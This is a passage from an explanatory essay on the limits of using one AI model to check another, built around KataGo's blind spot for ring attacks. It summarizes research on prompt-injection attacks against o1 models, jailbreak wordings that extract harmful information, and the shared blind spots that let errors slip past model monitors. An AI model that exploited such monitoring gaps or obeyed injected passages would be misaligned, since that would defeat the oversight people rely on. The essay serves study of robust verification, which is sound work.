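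If C is correct, the two results always match. If C is wrong, at least one of its rows differs from the true product, and a random column fails to reveal that row's difference exactly half the time. A wrong answer therefore passes one test with probability at most 1/2, two tests with at most 1/4, and 20 tests with less than one in a million. An opponent who chooses all three grids can't improve these odds, because the checker picks v afterwards. The tests don't share a blind spot because each uses a new random column.

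A language-model judge may choose the wrong answer with high confidence on one particular kind of question, and discarding its low-confidence judgments won't remove those errors. KataGo, for example, often rates its win as almost certain until just before it loses a ring of stones, so a user who reviewed only the positions it rated as uncertain would miss the danger.

Ghanem explains that a formal proof about a program covers only the property that someone wrote down, and that it relies on assumptions about the hardware and the software that translates the code. Similarly, an automated test that feeds a program unusual inputs can find crashes but may miss a leak of private data that doesn't cause a crash.

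People can be a good check on a machine, but they become less independent once they have seen its answer. Ghanem recommends that reviewers make their own judgement first. For a Go player, this would mean deciding whether a group is alive before looking at KataGo's estimate. He also recommends occasionally planting known errors, because people stop checking carefully when a system is almost always right.

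Giving the same model new information can also make it a more useful checker. Lan and colleagues' "examiner" was KataGo itself, given the best move from a related position as a hint. Han likewise recommends changing the model family, the type of evidence or the tools instead of adding more of the same checks. The new checker must also be accurate, since changing the model family alone did little to reduce shared errors in Gorbett and colleagues' tests.

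Gorbett and colleagues also looked for errors among the claims that two models' probes both accepted. They trained a classifier on both models' activations to rank these claims by how suspicious they were. When it was trained on the same kind of claims, between 31% and 48% of those in its most suspicious tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% in a random selection. It did much worse on unfamiliar collections. The classifier could help a reviewer decide which agreements to examine, but it needs examples with known answers and may fail on a new kind of error.

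### Whether the lesson extends beyond games

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier areas in which to build a robust AI. Go programs already play far better than people, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, learning to resist attacks doesn't conflict with learning to play well. The ring attack is also so well defined that people can teach a novice to stop it. If developers couldn't fix the weakness under these conditions, they will probably find it harder to protect systems that handle open-ended tasks.

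Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes are becoming more similar, which gives some support to this view. Logical inconsistencies like those found in chess engines can also occur outside games. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* gives two examples from models that are now old. GPT-4 forecast that sporting records would get worse in some later years, which is impossible, and GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if they had committed more crimes.

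Self-play engines have unusually narrow training. KataGo learned almost entirely from its own games, and it has no way to look up explanations or get help from a person. Language models learn from text by many people about many subjects, so they have more chances to correct a mistaken rule. But this difference may not be decisive. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games and still misjudged rings, and some situations will be rare in any training data.

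Extra computation may help language models more than it helps KataGo. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning helped OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that an attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, or the correct answer plus one. The attacks succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases they almost never succeeded, even though the researchers hadn't trained the models against them.

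Longer reasoning didn't reliably stop models from giving harmful information, however, because attackers could find wordings that the rules didn't clearly forbid. Zaremba and colleagues also tested an attack that tries to make a model reason less. They got their best results on tasks with a clear rule and an obvious right answer, and they didn't measure whether two models fail on the same inputs.

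Experiments in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) with models that process images and text suggest that extra computation helps more when a model is already robust. The paper proposes that this happens when the parts of an attack resemble the training data, an explanation that could fit both Go and language models. The paper didn't test Go, but KataGo fits the pattern, because search corrected many more of its mistakes after the nine rounds of training against ring attacks.

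The best argument against extending the lesson beyond games is that a checker there can often get evidence that doesn't come from another model's judgement, by running a program, consulting a database or asking an expert. Ghanem cites the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, where automated systems worked on real software without human help. They found 54 of the 63 security flaws that the organisers had planted and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. Such systems can test whether an input really crashes a program, which is a much more independent check than asking a second model whether the code looks safe. The contest doesn't show how they would do against someone who deliberately hid flaws in their shared blind spots.

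The lesson from Go applies most directly when one model approves another's answer after only reading it, because both then rely on learned judgement, as KataGo and Leela Zero do when they evaluate the same ring. It applies less when the checker runs a test that could prove both models wrong. But many important questions, such as whether a long-term plan is safe, have no quick test. Even when a test exists, the checker may have to decide whether to run it, and it may never do so if it is as confident as KataGo is about a doomed ring.
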